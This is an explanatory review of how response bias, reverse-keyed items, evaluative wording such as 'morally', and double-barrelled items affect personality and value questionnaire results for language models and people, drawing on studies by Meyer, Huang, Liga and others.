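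The formula assumes that the bias is equally large on both kinds of item and that both kinds are equally easy to agree with. If the reverse-keyed items were milder statements, an unbiased respondent would agree with more of them and appear to have a positive bias. Meyer and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out item difficulty and habits such as choosing extreme answers or the midpoint.

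### 56 models and 20,993 people

Meyer and colleagues tested 46 open models of 1 to 70 billion parameters and ten proprietary ones, including versions of Claude and GPT-5.4. They treated each model as one respondent, asked each item in a new chat, and set the temperature to zero to remove random sampling.

One battery was a 300-item personality inventory that measures five traits, with 40 to 60 percent of each trait's items reverse-keyed. The human comparison came from 20,993 people who had completed it. The other battery was a set of 24 measures of risk preference, which combined questionnaires with tasks such as choosing between lotteries. Its human comparison came from 1,507 people. The two batteries contain 29 instruments if each trait and risk measure is counted separately, and none of them measures values.

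To see what makes respondents differ, the researchers correlated *F* with *R* across respondents. The correlation is negative if they differ mainly in the trait, because those with a high *F* then have a low *R*, and positive if they differ mainly in response bias.

| Trait | Correlation across models | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | +0.73 | −0.73 |
| Conscientiousness | +0.64 | −0.74 |
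| Extraversion | +0.81 | −0.75 |
| Agreeableness | +0.61 | −0.69 |
| Neuroticism | +0.68 | −0.82 |

The correlation ρ also gives the share of the differences that bias explains. If trait and bias are independent, the covariance of *F* and *R* is the variance of the bias minus the variance of the trait, and each mean has a variance equal to their sum. It follows that

share due to bias = variance of *b* / (variance of θ + variance of *b*) = (1 + ρ)/2

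For neuroticism, bias explained (1 + 0.68)/2 = 84 percent of the variation between models and (1 − 0.82)/2 = 9 percent of the variation between people. Across the five traits, it explained 81 to 90 percent in models and 9 to 16 percent in people.

Five models gave the same number to every item in the inventory. Excluding them lowered the correlations to between 0.55 and 0.74. Models misreading negations, which are common in reverse-keyed items, could also explain the positive correlations, but excluding the reverse-keyed items with negations hardly changed the results.

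The bias was weaker in more capable models, though the evidence for a trend is mixed and ten models are too few for a firm estimate. Among the open models, larger ones had slightly less bias, but the correlation with size was not significant for any trait. The proprietary models had less bias than the open ones, and the difference was significant for agreeableness and neuroticism. The proprietary models' typical bias matched that of the median person on agreeableness and conscientiousness and was about twice as large on openness and extraversion.

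Some models leaned towards high answers and others towards low ones, so the bias was not simply acquiescence. Meyer and colleagues found that the direction and size of the bias were stable within a questionnaire but less stable between questionnaires and tasks. They could not say what causes it.

### How the choice of items makes a profile

A standard score combines both kinds of item after reversing the answers to the reverse-keyed ones. On the model above, the expected score is θ + *b*(1 − 2*p*), where *p* is the share of reverse-keyed items. For the example respondent, the same answering habits produce very different scores:

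| Share of reverse-keyed items | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 4.2 |
| One quarter | 3.8 |
| Half | 3.4 |
| All | 2.6 |

The mix of items can even create a false personality profile. Suppose a model has a trait level of 3 on both extraversion and conscientiousness, and a bias of 0.8. If a researcher measures extraversion with only forward-keyed items and conscientiousness with only reverse-keyed items, the model scores 3.8 and 2.2 and appears sociable but careless.

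Meyer and colleagues made the corresponding comparison with real answers, scoring each respondent once from the forward-keyed items and once from the reverse-keyed ones. The two profiles nearly coincided for the average person but differed for the models. The average size of the bias was 0.23 for proprietary models, 0.48 for open models and 0.09 for the average person. The last figure somewhat understates people's bias, because opposite biases cancel when researchers average over people. The models' bias was larger on the risk instruments (0.51) than on the personality instruments (0.30). The researchers suggest that training data may contain more about personality tests, and how people answer them, than about risk instruments.

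The data also show how much response bias can inflate Cronbach's alpha. On instruments with few or no reverse-keyed items, the models' alpha ranged from 0.85 to 0.96, which psychologists would normally welcome. On balanced instruments, the average correlation between items was close to zero and alpha fell as low as −0.52. Across the 29 instruments, the share of reverse-keyed items correlated with the average inter-item correlation at −0.95 in models and −0.41 in people. The relationship held when the researchers showed the model earlier items, read its answers from probabilities, or reversed the order of the options.

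This weakens the part of the case for the noise view that rests on high reliability coefficients, unless the scales contain enough reverse-keyed items.

### Variation between models and the content of one model's answers

The figure of 81 to 90 percent describes differences between models, not the share of any one model's answers that comes from bias. In an invented example, two models have the same benevolence level of 4.5 on a five-point scale, with biases of +0.2 and −0.2. They would score 4.7 and 4.3, so bias would account for the entire difference between them but only a small part of each score.

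| | Forward mean | Reverse mean |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 4.7 | 1.7 |
| Model B | 4.3 | 1.3 |

The difference between these models comes entirely from bias. But both clearly accept the forward-keyed items and reject the reverse-keyed ones, so their answers depend largely on the content of the items. A researcher could not rank the two models on benevolence, but could say that both endorse it.

Developers train many assistants to behave similarly, which could leave little trait variation between them. Zierahn and colleagues found such small differences between models' personality scores. They also compared some models with their base versions, and the results suggested that alignment training had moved scores towards socially desirable traits. A shift that all models share raises their average score but adds nothing to the variation between them. A large share of bias therefore does not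 refute the view that models recognise which answers are approved and give them.

Unlike models A and B, the models in Meyer and colleagues' data had trait estimates that clustered near the midpoint of the scale on all five traits, so for many of them item content had little effect even on the individual model's answers. Most were small and medium-sized open models, and the researchers asked the items one at a time, which had also kept GPT-4's scores nearer the midpoint in Salecha and colleagues' experiment.

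### Acquiescence and the word "no"

An acquiescent model would say "yes" too often. Braun tested five models for this with questions about legal texts in English, German and Polish. A neutral version named two options, such as "valid" and "void". Other versions asked whether a clause was valid, whether the model agreed that it was valid, and whether it disagreed.

In English, the models chose the answer equivalent to "valid" less often in the yes-or-no versions than in the neutral one. Braun concluded that the models lean towards the word "no", whether it expresses agreement or disagreement. The German and Polish results showed no clear pattern.

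The counts also allow a comparison that uses the "disagree" question as a reversed item. A model that answers by content alone will give opposite answers to "Do you agree?" and "Do you disagree?", so exactly half of its answers over both versions of the 3,394 English questions should be "no".

| Model | "No" when asked if it agrees | "No" when asked if it disagrees | Share of "no" in both |
|---|---|---|---|
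| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,115 | 1,390 | 37% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 1,978 | 734 | 40% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 837 | 1,605 | 36% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2,105 | 269 | 35% |
| GPT-4o | 1,977 | 1,476 | 51% |

By this measure, four of the five models lean towards "yes" and GPT-4o barely leans either way. The two conclusions differ because Braun used the neutral version as the baseline. That version always listed the option equivalent to "yes" first, so a preference for the first option could have inflated the baseline. The new comparison has a similar weakness. Its instruction always printed "Yes" before "No", so the apparent lean towards "yes" may be a preference for the first option.

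These questions have correct answers and concern contracts, so they provide little evidence about how often models agree with value items. But they show that a researcher can find a bias in either direction unless the design separates the effect of the word from the effect of its position.

### Position, word and verdict

When a model answers "no" to a question that ends "yes or no", it chooses the last option, the word "no" and the negative verdict at once. Huang (2026), in *The yes-no bias of large language models reflects answer order and wording*, separates these for moral dilemmas. The study used 20 dilemmas, most of them about sacrificing someone's interests for a greater good. Nineteen came from Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder, who had found a yes-no bias in models but not in people.

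Huang first crossed the verb with the order of the options. Half of the questions asked whether the model approved of the action and half whether it opposed it. Half printed "yes" first and half "no". For each order, the bias is

gap = P(favours the action | "approve") − P(favours the action | "oppose")

A model favours the action by saying "yes" to the first question or "no" to the second. A pull towards "no" lowers the first probability and raises the second, which makes the gap negative. Reversing the order of the options then splits the gap into two parts:

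position effect = (gap with "yes" first − gap with "no" first)/2

word effect = (gap with "yes" first + gap with "no" first)/2

For Claude Sonnet 4.6 without extended reasoning, the gap was −0.32 with "yes" first. The position effect was −0.18 and the word effect −0.14, which implies a gap of +0.04 with "no" first. Always printing "yes" first would therefore show a clear bias towards "no", while always printing "no" first would show almost none. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a larger bias, with −0.33 from position and −0.53 from the word. GPT-5.5 and two Gemini models had almost no bias.

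Finally, Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with the letters A and B to separate the word "no" from the negative verdict. Each letter stood for each verdict in half of the prompts, so a model inclined to reject whatever the question proposes should do so under either letter. In seven configurations of five models, this verdict effect was close to zero, although the estimates for Haiku were imprecise. With the actual words, the bias towards "no" had reached −0.52. The letters did not remove every bias, and Haiku's position effect was larger with letters (−0.57) than with words (−0.39).

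A later version of the paper extends the tests to ten models in 23 configurations and finds an exception. GPT-5.6 Luna without reasoning had a verdict effect of 0.42 with the letters A and B. When Huang reworded the whole question to reverse it, the verdict effect fell to 0.13, with a confidence interval that included zero, while the effect of the words "yes" and "no" grew from −0.03 to −0.29. Two reasonable ways of reversing a question can therefore lead to different conclusions about the same model's bias.

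### When a bias changes the answer

Huang also asked the models to rate how acceptable each action and its alternative were. The difference between the two ratings gives a graded stance from −1 (firmly against the action) to +1 (firmly for it). A formula links this stance to the forced choice:

*P*₊ = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ + *f*)/*s*)) and *P*₋ = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − *f*)/*s*))

*P*₊ and *P*₋ are the probabilities of favouring the action in two versions of the question that push the answer in opposite directions, such as the two orders of the options. θ is the stance, and e is the base of natural logarithms. The framing susceptibility *f* is how far the version shifts the stance (Huang writes *m*, which here already stands for the midpoint). *s* measures decisiveness. When *s* is small, the probability jumps from near 0 to near 1 as the stance passes zero, and when *s* is large, the choice depends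 only weakly on the stance.

For Sonnet without extended reasoning, *f* for position was −0.13. If *s* is 0.16, which is in the range Huang estimated for the Claude models, then on a dilemma with a stance of 0, the probability of choosing the same option is 0.31 in one order and 0.69 in the other, so the order decides the likely answer. With a stance of 0.6, the probabilities are 0.95 and 0.99, so the same bias has almost no visible effect when the model has a firm view.

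A small average bias could therefore mean either that the model is insensitive to order or that the test contains only questions on which the model has firm views. For value questionnaires, the formula suggests that response bias matters most on items the model neither clearly accepts nor rejects, though nobody has fitted the formula to such items.

The graded stances were much more stable than the forced choices. Huang varied the wording of the rating question, the length of the scale, which end meant "acceptable", and whether the model rated the action or its alternative. A frontier model's stance on a dilemma typically had a standard deviation of 0.12 to 0.21 across these forms, equivalent to about 0.24 to 0.42 points on a five-point scale. This variation is small enough to preserve most of the order of the dilemmas, but it isn't negligible. Most of it came from reversing the direction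 of the scale. For a small open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the standard deviation was 0.40 without extended reasoning and 0.18 with it.

Stability would mean little if a model rated everything near the middle, as Nemotron 3 Nano, another small open model, did. The frontier models' stances differed widely between dilemmas. For most of these models, the stances also agreed well with the action the model chose when it could answer in free text.

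### How far the two studies conflict

Meyer and colleagues conclude that the apparent profiles are artefacts of the instrument, while Huang concludes that frontier models have a coherent moral scale. Much of this conflict arises because the studies calculated different things. Meyer and colleagues compared models on one trait, whereas Huang calculated how consistent one model's judgements were across many dilemmas. A model can rank 20 dilemmas in the same order on every form of the questionnaire even if response bias accounts for most of its difference from other models.

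The models and questions also differ. The first study tested mostly open models with at most 70 billion parameters, while Huang mainly tested recent proprietary models and found serious problems in the small open ones. A dilemma gives a model a detailed situation to judge, whereas an item such as "I like to go to parties" is about a life that a language model does not have, so the model may have little content to base its answer on.

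The studies agree that labels and positions can push answers in directions that vary from model to model, and that a researcher can measure this only by reversing the question or the options. Meyer and colleagues propose reversing the response scale for half of the items in a questionnaire, but they had not tested this. The frontier models did fairly well under a similar manipulation in Huang's graded ratings.

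Whether models differ in content at all is still disputed. In Huang's data, Gemini 3 Flash rated as acceptable several sacrificial actions that the other frontier models rejected. On one dilemma its stance was +0.99, compared with an average of −0.67. Its ratings favored the action whether high or low numbers meant acceptable, and it argued for the action in free text. A response bias can't explain that pattern. This is only one model on a few dilemmas, but it shows that some differences between models persist when the scale is reversed. It is unknown whether differences on value items would also persist.

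### Reversed items in people and in value questionnaires

In human data too, reversed items often form their own cluster in statistical analyses, as if they measured a separate trait. Ponce, Torres Irribarra and colleagues (2023), in *The Ephemeral Nature of Wording Effects*, examined this in a self-esteem scale and an optimism scale. Only a small proportion of 5,953 people answered forward and reversed items inconsistently on both scales, although the wording effects on the two scales were related, which might suggest a lasting personal style. In a second sample of 3,712 people, few repeatedly answered inconsistently over three rounds of the survey.

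The standard statistical model had therefore made a minority's answers look like a trait that everyone shared. Careless reading is one possible cause, since a person who misses the word "not" gives the opposite of the answer they intended. Ponce and colleagues still recommend including reversed items. The human results suggest that a language model's inconsistent answers to a reversed item can come from misreading as well as from a preference for part of the scale.

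Meyer and colleagues note that many widely used instruments have few reversed items or none. The value questionnaires MFQ-2 and PVQ-RR have none. Without reversed items, *F* is the only available mean, and no calculation can split it into θ and *b*. Centring removes the bias only if the bias is equally large on every item.

Reversed value items are hard to write because being indifferent to a value is different from opposing it. On the six-point PVQ scale, whose midpoint is 3.5, a respondent who doesn't care about money might answer 2 to both "It is important to him to be rich" and "It is important to him to avoid wealth". The formula would then estimate a trait level of 3.5 and a bias of −1.5, although both answers were sincere. If the reversed item were "He does not care whether he is rich", the same respondent might answer 5, and the estimated bias would be zero.

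Human raters could check which reversed statements mean the opposite of the originals before researchers give them to models. A value questionnaire with enough of these pairs would show whether a model that scores high on benevolence also rejects statements of indifference to other people. If the model agreed with both kinds of statement, its benevolence score would largely reflect how it uses the response scale.

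## Whether adding a word such as "moral" changes the answer

No published experiment appears to have tested whether adding or removing only a word such as "moral", "ethical", "wrong" or "virtue" in value or emotion items changes language models' answers. Jung and colleagues came close when they introduced "morally wrong" into a reworded Moral Foundations Questionnaire item, but they also changed other words.

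The available evidence comes from surveys of people, sentences that models completed, and models' ratings of other kinds of text. This evidence is hard to apply to questionnaires for models because an evaluative word such as "moral" can affect an answer in several ways.

### What the added word can do

Adding a word such as "moral" can narrow the question. Someone who loves parties will say that the PVQ item "It is important to him to have a good time" describes him well. If the wording were "morally important", he would probably say that it doesn't, because he doesn't see parties as a moral matter. Narrowing should lower agreement a lot on items about pleasure or wealth and only a little on items about caring for others. Other qualifiers should also narrow the question. For example, "financially important" would lower agreement with the item on having a good time but not with an item on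 being rich.

The term can also signal which answer people approve of. In the MFQ-2 item "Caring for people who have suffered is an important virtue", "virtue" signals that agreement is the admirable answer. If models respond to this signal, they should agree more with this item than with a version that says "an important activity". Placing a heading such as "Questions about morality" above the unchanged items should also move answers towards the approved end, since it gives a similar signal without altering any claim. The signal may add little when a model already recognises the construct being measured, as Song and colleagues found models often do.

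Finally, the term can make the claim stronger. Many people would accept the MFQ-2 item "Everyone should try to comfort people who are going through something hard" but not the statement that it is morally wrong not to try. Stronger claims are harder to accept, so adding the term should lower agreement with both an item and its reversal. If the term acted as a signal instead, it would raise agreement with one and lower it with the other. If only strength matters, an intensifier without moral content, such as "extremely", should have the same effect on every topic.

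These effects can cancel out. If "morally" raised agreement with a care item by 0.3 points by acting as a signal and lowered it by 0.3 points by making the claim stronger, a single minimal pair would show no difference.

### Where the questionnaires already contain evaluative terms

In the relevance part of the first version of the MFQ, respondents are instructed to consider how they "decide whether something is right or wrong". The response options use similar wording, and the lowest is that a consideration "has nothing to do with my judgments of right and wrong". An item such as "Whether or not someone suffered emotionally" therefore has a moral frame although it contains no evaluative term. To remove that frame, a researcher would have to rewrite the instruction and the options, which would affect every item in that part.

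In the MFQ-2, the moral terms are in the items themselves. Besides the two care items, Aksoy's list includes "I believe chastity is an important virtue" for purity and "I think obedience to parents is an important virtue" for authority. Few people would deny that compassion is a virtue, but respondents disagree about whether chastity is one. Deleting "virtue" from the chastity item would leave "chastity is important", which a person could accept for practical reasons. The same deletion may therefore change what a purity item measures without changing what a care item measures.

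A broader definition of evaluative terms would include "should" and "ought", which appear in 14 of the 36 items. Loyalty and proportionality each have four of these items; care, equality and purity each have two; and authority has none. If these words raised each answer by half a point, the means for loyalty and proportionality would rise by 0.33 and those for care, equality and purity by 0.17, while the mean for authority would stay the same. The order of the foundations could then change because of wording alone.

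### Reworded moral items in older models

Hämmerl, Deiseroth and colleagues (2022) encountered this problem with the first MFQ in *Speaking Multiple Languages Affects the Moral Bias of Language Models*. Their models converted sentences into embeddings rather than answering questions. The researchers used verbs with good and bad connotations to find a "moral direction" in the embeddings, then scored each questionnaire item along it, mostly between −1 (bad) and 1 (good). They treated a positive score as agreement.

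Several items received negative scores although the researchers expected some agreement. Many of these items contained words with strongly negative associations, and several expressed a negative moral judgement. The researchers therefore reworded them and usually reversed the scoring. For example, they changed "morally wrong" to "morally right" in the item on unequal inheritance and reversed its scoring. The reversal is imperfect because a person can think unequal inheritance is neither morally wrong nor morally right. They also changed an item about calling acts wrong because they are unnatural to one about calling acts right because they are natural, but kept its scoring the same.

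Evaluative words evidently influenced these scores strongly. But a sentence that condemns injustice has a negative tone even if the respondent agrees with it, and the method could not separate tone from agreement. Even "It is better to do good than to do bad", a check on whether respondents are paying attention, scored from −0.55 to slightly above zero. Current models choose from response options and can agree with a negative statement, so the 2022 results cannot be used to estimate how much the word "wrong" would change their answers.

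### The effect of "morally" on people

*Wording effects in moral judgments* (O'Hara, Sinnott-Armstrong and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2010) reports an experiment that directly tested whether adding "morally" changes people's judgments. In it, 740 adults in the United States read 15 short stories, including trolley problems, cases of lying and taboo sexual acts. They rated from 1 to 9 how much they agreed with a statement that the act was "wrong", "inappropriate", "forbidden" or "blameworthy". Each participant saw the same phrase for every story, and for a random half of them "morally" preceded the adjective.

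| Stories | Mean with "morally" | Mean without it | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 15 | 5.57 | 5.76 | 0.008 |
| Two about disgusting eating habits | 3.37 | 4.09 | 0.027 |

Higher numbers mean stronger condemnation, so people were slightly more accepting when the statement included "morally". The effect size, generalized eta-squared, is roughly the share of variation in the answers that a factor explains. Overall, "morally" explained less than 1 percent, and the choice of adjective explained 1.9 percent, with means from 5.45 for "blameworthy" to 5.81 for "wrong". The order of the stories explained more in the trolley problems, at 7.9 percent.

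The researchers tested six groups of stories separately, and "morally" had a significant effect only on the two about eating. It lowered condemnation of sloppy eating from 2.66 to 2.31 in private and from 5.52 to 4.44 in public. This pattern fits narrowing best, because eating sloppily in public is bad manners, which a person can call inappropriate without thinking it immoral. Condemnation should have risen if "morally" had signalled the approved answer, and it should have fallen in the other groups too if the word had mainly strengthened the claim.

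O'Hara and colleagues concluded that researchers can compare studies that use different moral terms, though they advised caution with questions about purity. They acknowledged that asking each person about varied situations may have hidden some effects. *It's not right but it's permitted* (2017) compared seven terms for moral judgement, using three sacrificial dilemmas and 660 participants. The differences were subtle, but the paper argues that they matter for theory and method. Neither study used value questionnaires, so the small effects may not apply to items about what is important in a person's life.

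### "Morally" in sentences that models complete

Liga, Yu and Magnini ran the closest test on language models in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026). They tested 14 open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters on 227 pairs of short phrases, such as "Comforting a crying child at the playground" and "Mocking a crying child at the playground". Some pairs concerned other norms, such as greeting or avoiding the host at a party, and others described things, such as the taste of strawberries. Five people rated the pairs without knowing their intended categories, and the researchers dropped the pairs that did not fit.

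Each phrase followed two example sentences and ended in either "is" or "is morally". A phrase's score is the total probability the model assigned to 14 approving words as the next word, minus the total for 14 disapproving words. The gap is the better phrase's score minus the worse phrase's score, and can be at most 2. The table shows the median gap across the 14 models.

| Pairs | Ending in "is" | Ending in "is morally" |
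|---|---|---|
| Moral | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Other norms | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Descriptions of things | 0.64 | 0.37 |

The effect of "morally" depended on the topic, which partly fits the idea that the word narrows the question to moral matters. If the models had read the word strictly, the gap would also have shrunk for the other norms, because the human raters gave these pairs an average moral relevance of only 0.2 out of 3. But the prompts gave the models no obvious way to reply that something was not a moral matter.

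The wider gap for moral pairs could arise without a firmer verdict, because "morally" also made the listed words more likely on these pairs. Suppose a model gives approving words a probability of 0.50 and disapproving words 0.10 after the better phrase, for a score of 0.40. If these probabilities rise to 0.75 and 0.15, the score becomes 0.60, although approval is still five times as likely as disapproval. The effect of "morally" could be smaller in a questionnaire, because the model has to choose one of the listed options.

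Liga and colleagues also examined the models' internal activity. They had previously identified features, or patterns of activity, that separated moral prompts from neutral ones. Most of these responded to the word "morally" itself. When descriptions of things ended in "morally", the features were 70 to 99 percent as active as on moral phrases with the same ending. Removing the word reduced their activity on moral phrases to between 1 and 33 percent of its former level. "Ethically" produced about four fifths of the response to "morally", "socially" about half and "logically" about a third. The features captured little of the difference between better and worse phrases, so they don't explain how the word changes a verdict.

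The parts of the models that most affected moral verdicts contributed about equally to verdicts on prudence, manners, taste and evidence. Yet when asked what kind of matter a phrase concerned, the models ranked the human raters' category first among the five norms for 81 to 92 percent of the prompts. The models can therefore distinguish a moral question from a question of manners, even though they use many of the same parts to judge both.

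### Mixing moral value with grammar and price

If models judge different kinds of good with the same mechanism, one kind of judgement might influence another. Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) tested this in *Value Entanglement* with 17 actions that ranged from very immoral to very moral. They wrote 68 sentences, four for each action, with different numbers of grammatical errors. In a second set of 68, they added a cheap or expensive object to the background, such as a nurse's watch during a kidney donation. Morality was therefore almost unrelated to grammar or price.

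People distinguished morality from grammar, and their average ratings of the two correlated at only 0.05. The next table shows how five models' ratings of grammar and economic value correlated with the correct standard and with people's moral ratings. The correct standard is people's grammar ratings for grammar and the logarithm of the object's retail price for economic value.

| Model | Grammar ratings: correct standard | Grammar ratings: morality | Economic ratings: correct standard | Economic ratings: morality |
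|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.72 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.73 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.81 | 0.14 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.54 | 0.34 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.96 | 0.09 | 0.61 | 0.46 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.96 | 0.08 | 0.78 | 0.28 |

Qwen 2.5 7B rated the grammar of a correct sentence about abandoning one's children at −3.77 on a scale from −10 to 10, and that of a sentence about spending retirement savings on clean water at 9.29. Morality influenced the models' ratings of grammar and economic value, but not the other way round. Their moral ratings correlated at 0.91 or more with people's and hardly at all with grammar or price. When Cho and colleagues reversed the internal activity associated with morality in Qwen 2.5 7B, its economic ratings became more accurate, and their correlation with price rose from 0.20 to as much as 0.55. They did not find morality influencing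 other ratings in the behaviour of large proprietary models.

The grammar results are more convincing than the economic ones. The researchers collected no human ratings of economic value, so people might also mix economic value with morality. The models also had to rate whole sentences, and an action such as giving away retirement savings involves a lot of money regardless of which watch is in the background.

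Given these findings, adding "moral" to a value item could plausibly change a model's answer. A model that doesn't fully separate kinds of good might answer a question about importance partly according to moral approval, and a word such as "moral" could strengthen that tendency. But the researchers varied what the sentences described and did not add such words to a fixed item. The one-way influence could also make the word's effect smaller. If moral approval already shapes a model's answer to "important", changing the word to "morally important" may make little difference. The change could matter more for a model that separates importance from moral approval.

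### An experiment that would settle the question

A decisive experiment would give models several versions of each value item. The versions of the hedonism item could be as follows.

| Version | Wording | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Original | It is important to him to have a good time. | Starting point |
| Neutral word | It is personally important to him to have a good time. | The effect of adding any word |
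| Evaluative term | It is morally important to him to have a good time. | The effect of "morally" |
| Other qualifier | It is socially important to him to have a good time. | Narrowing without morality |
| Intensifier | It is extremely important to him to have a good time. | A stronger claim |
| Heading | The original under "Questions about morality" | A signal without a change in the claim |

The main result would be

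effect of "morally" = average answer with "morally" − average answer with "personally"

Adding any word makes an item longer and less like the published text, so the test of "moral" needs a comparison version with a neutral word such as "personally". Human raters would first have to confirm that "personally" leaves the meaning almost unchanged. For the MFQ-2, "quality" could replace "virtue".

A human sample should answer the same versions, so that researchers can tell whether the word affects models more than it affects people. The experiment should also include reversed items and both orders of the response options, because a response bias could otherwise look like an effect of the word.

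The number of items limits what the experiment could detect. If the effect of "morally" varies between items with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the average effect over the 57 items of the PVQ-RR has a standard error of about 0.07, and the experiment would usually detect an average shift of 0.2 points. O'Hara and colleagues found a shift of 0.19 points in people on a nine-point scale. That corresponds to about 0.12 points on the PVQ's six-point scale, and the experiment would often miss it. With only the four "virtue" items of the MFQ-2, the standard error would be 0.25.

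If adding "morally" had no effect, the models might have overlooked the word. To check, researchers would also need to test pairs of wordings with clearly different meanings. Schröder and colleagues used a scenario about someone who pays off debts before buying things for themselves. When they replaced "things for themselves" with "food for their children", people's average moral rating fell from 2.56 to −0.32, while GPT-4o-mini's rose slightly, from 3.70 to 3.81.

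## How models answer double-barrelled items

Many items in the 40-item Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ-40) contain two claims, and deleting one of them can change the answer much more than deleting a single word. One of the power items describes a man who thinks it is important to be rich and who wants a lot of money and expensive things. A miser would agree that being rich is important but would not want the expensive things. If he answers 3, a researcher can't tell whether he rated the first claim, the second or a mixture of the two.

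The two claims in a double-barrelled item often also differ in kind. The first is typically about what is important to the person, and the second is about a wish, taste or habit. For example, people can want expensive things and still think money matters little in life.

Some items combine two reactions in one sentence. One purity item in the MFQ-2 is about being upset when people use foul language. Agreement could express distress, disapproval or both. A teacher who often hears swearing may still disapprove of it but no longer feel upset. A model that denies having feelings might reject the item for that reason alone, which would lower its purity score even if it disapproved of swearing.

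### Why one joint score fits several rules

Suppose a model rates two claims separately, giving 5 out of 6 to the claim about being rich and 2 to the claim about expensive things. If it gives the complete item a 2, it may require both claims to hold. A 3.5 suggests that it averages the two ratings, and a 5 suggests that it relies mainly on the first claim.

The next table shows why one item isn't enough to identify the rule. Each row gives the rating of each claim on its own, then the joint answer each rule predicts.

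| First claim, second claim | Both must hold | Averaging | Either is enough | First dominates | Second dominates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 5, 2 | 2 | 3.5 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| 2, 5 | 2 | 3.5 | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| 2, 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

For the item about being rich, a joint answer of 2 could come from a model that requires both claims or from one that responds only to the second. To distinguish these rules, the researcher needs an item whose first claim has the lower rating. Items whose claims receive equal ratings don't help, because all five rules predict the same answer. This is a problem with models that rate nearly everything about caring for others close to the top of the scale.

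An average of 3.5 is ambiguous too. It must come from several runs, since no respondent can choose 3.5. A model that averages the two claims would answer 3 in some runs and 4 in others, with a standard deviation of about 0.5. A model that responds to the first claim in half of the runs and to the second in the other half would answer 5 and 2, with the same mean but a standard deviation of 1.5, and readers can't tell these models apart if researchers publish only the mean.

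The claims may also change each other's meaning. "Rich" might suggest security by itself but can suggest showing off after a sentence about expensive things. The joint answer could then be 1, which is lower than either separate rating and which none of the five rules predicts.

### Why Schwartz shortened the items

When Schwartz and his collaborators refined the theory of values in 2012, they wrote a new 57-item version of the questionnaire and limited each item to a single sentence to avoid double-barrelled items. They also wanted the questionnaire to measure narrower values. The items for each of the original ten values covered such different content that people's answers to them often correlated weakly. Tradition, for example, included both religious observance and modesty, and it had the lowest internal reliability of the ten. In the refined theory, modesty belongs to a separate value,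 humility.

The European Social Survey more recently made a similar change to its shorter scale. In *Revision and Cross-cultural Adaptation of the Human Values Scale for Self-completion Modes*, Sommer, Dorer and colleagues (2025), including Schwartz, explain that single statements reduce the burden on respondents and address a common criticism of the old double-barrelled items. The survey was also moving from interviews to online and paper questionnaires, which work better with short items that fit every respondent.

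| Value | Old item, in short | New item: "It is important to this person …" |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | New ideas and creativity are important to him. He likes to be original in what he does. | to develop their own opinions |
| Conformity | In his view, people should do as they are told. They should also obey the rules when nobody can see them. | never to violate rules or regulations |

In both rows, the developers did more than delete a sentence. The new self-direction item drops creativity and introduces opinions, so a different answer could come from the new content, the shorter form or the change from "him" to "this person". Sommer and colleagues warn that scores from the two scales are not directly comparable. They expect the relative importance of the values to remain largely stable, but acknowledge that nobody can verify this until the new data are available.

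To find double-barrelled items, a researcher has to count claims rather than sentences. One new security item makes two claims in a single sentence about a state that "is strong and can defend its citizens", since a pacifist might want a strong welfare state with no army. The new tradition item has two sentences but makes one claim, because the second sentence only explains that traditions can be cultural, family or religious.

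Single-sentence items can work well with people. In *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups*, Schwartz and Cieciuch found that the PVQ-RR, a later revision of the 57-item version, measured 15 of its 19 values reliably in the vast majority of groups and two more in most groups. That doesn't show how much the single-sentence items contributed, since the developers also defined the values more narrowly.

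### What happens when people answer shortened items

Experiments that randomly assign people to different versions of the same items give better evidence. *Double Barreled Questions* (Menold, 2020) reports two such experiments. Some respondents answered double-barrelled questions, and others answered versions that kept only one part. The average answers differed between versions, and so did the loadings and intercepts that link the items to the construct. At least one of the single-part versions had higher validity than the double-barrelled original.

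People took no longer to answer the double-barrelled questions, and sometimes took less time. Menold concluded that respondents may understand the two parts differently and answer only one of them. The response times fit this explanation, because weighing two claims should take longer than weighing one. They don't prove it, since a second phrase that repeats or clarifies the first could also speed up an answer.

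In a follow-up, *On the Relationship Between Item Stem Formulation and Criterion Validity* (2022), Menold and Raykov found that whether an item has one sentence or two can affect how well scores correlate with an outside measure.

The main opposing evidence comes from *Don't Keep It Too Simple*, which compared two versions of a personality test, the Big Five Inventory-2, in a sample of 2,234 adults in the United States and Britain. The original has 60 short phrases. For the simplified version, experts cut 29 of the phrases to a single part and put another 26 into plainer language.

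The average answers to 25 of the 60 items differed by at least 0.2 standard deviations between the original and simplified versions. Reliability hardly changed, with an average Cronbach's alpha of 0.86 for the five original trait scales and 0.85 for the simplified ones. The two versions had almost the same correlations with life satisfaction, health and income. But the simplified items reproduced the expected structure of traits less well. None of the five traits met the conditions for comparing average scores between versions.

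The researchers attribute the weaker structure to vagueness. "Can be cold and uncaring" became "Can be cold", which could also describe someone who is merely reserved. In the original, "uncaring" specifies the kind of coldness. The second half of a PVQ item may similarly clarify the first, so deleting it could make the item ambiguous even though it is no longer double-barrelled.

The direction of the changes hints at how people combine two claims. If people agree only when both hold, removing one can raise agreement but never lower it. Of the 25 items that changed noticeably, 17 received more agreement in the simplified version. The other eight received less, which contradicts a strict version of that rule. However, the experts also changed vocabulary, so these counts include items that never had two parts.

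Researchers have also split the 21-item PVQ in a small experiment with students in Austria and South Africa. The students answered the published version first and later rated each sentence separately. The split version did better on an overall statistical test, but neither version did better in a second, non-statistical comparison. Because every student saw the joined items first, any difference between the versions could also have come from the passage of time or familiarity with the questions.

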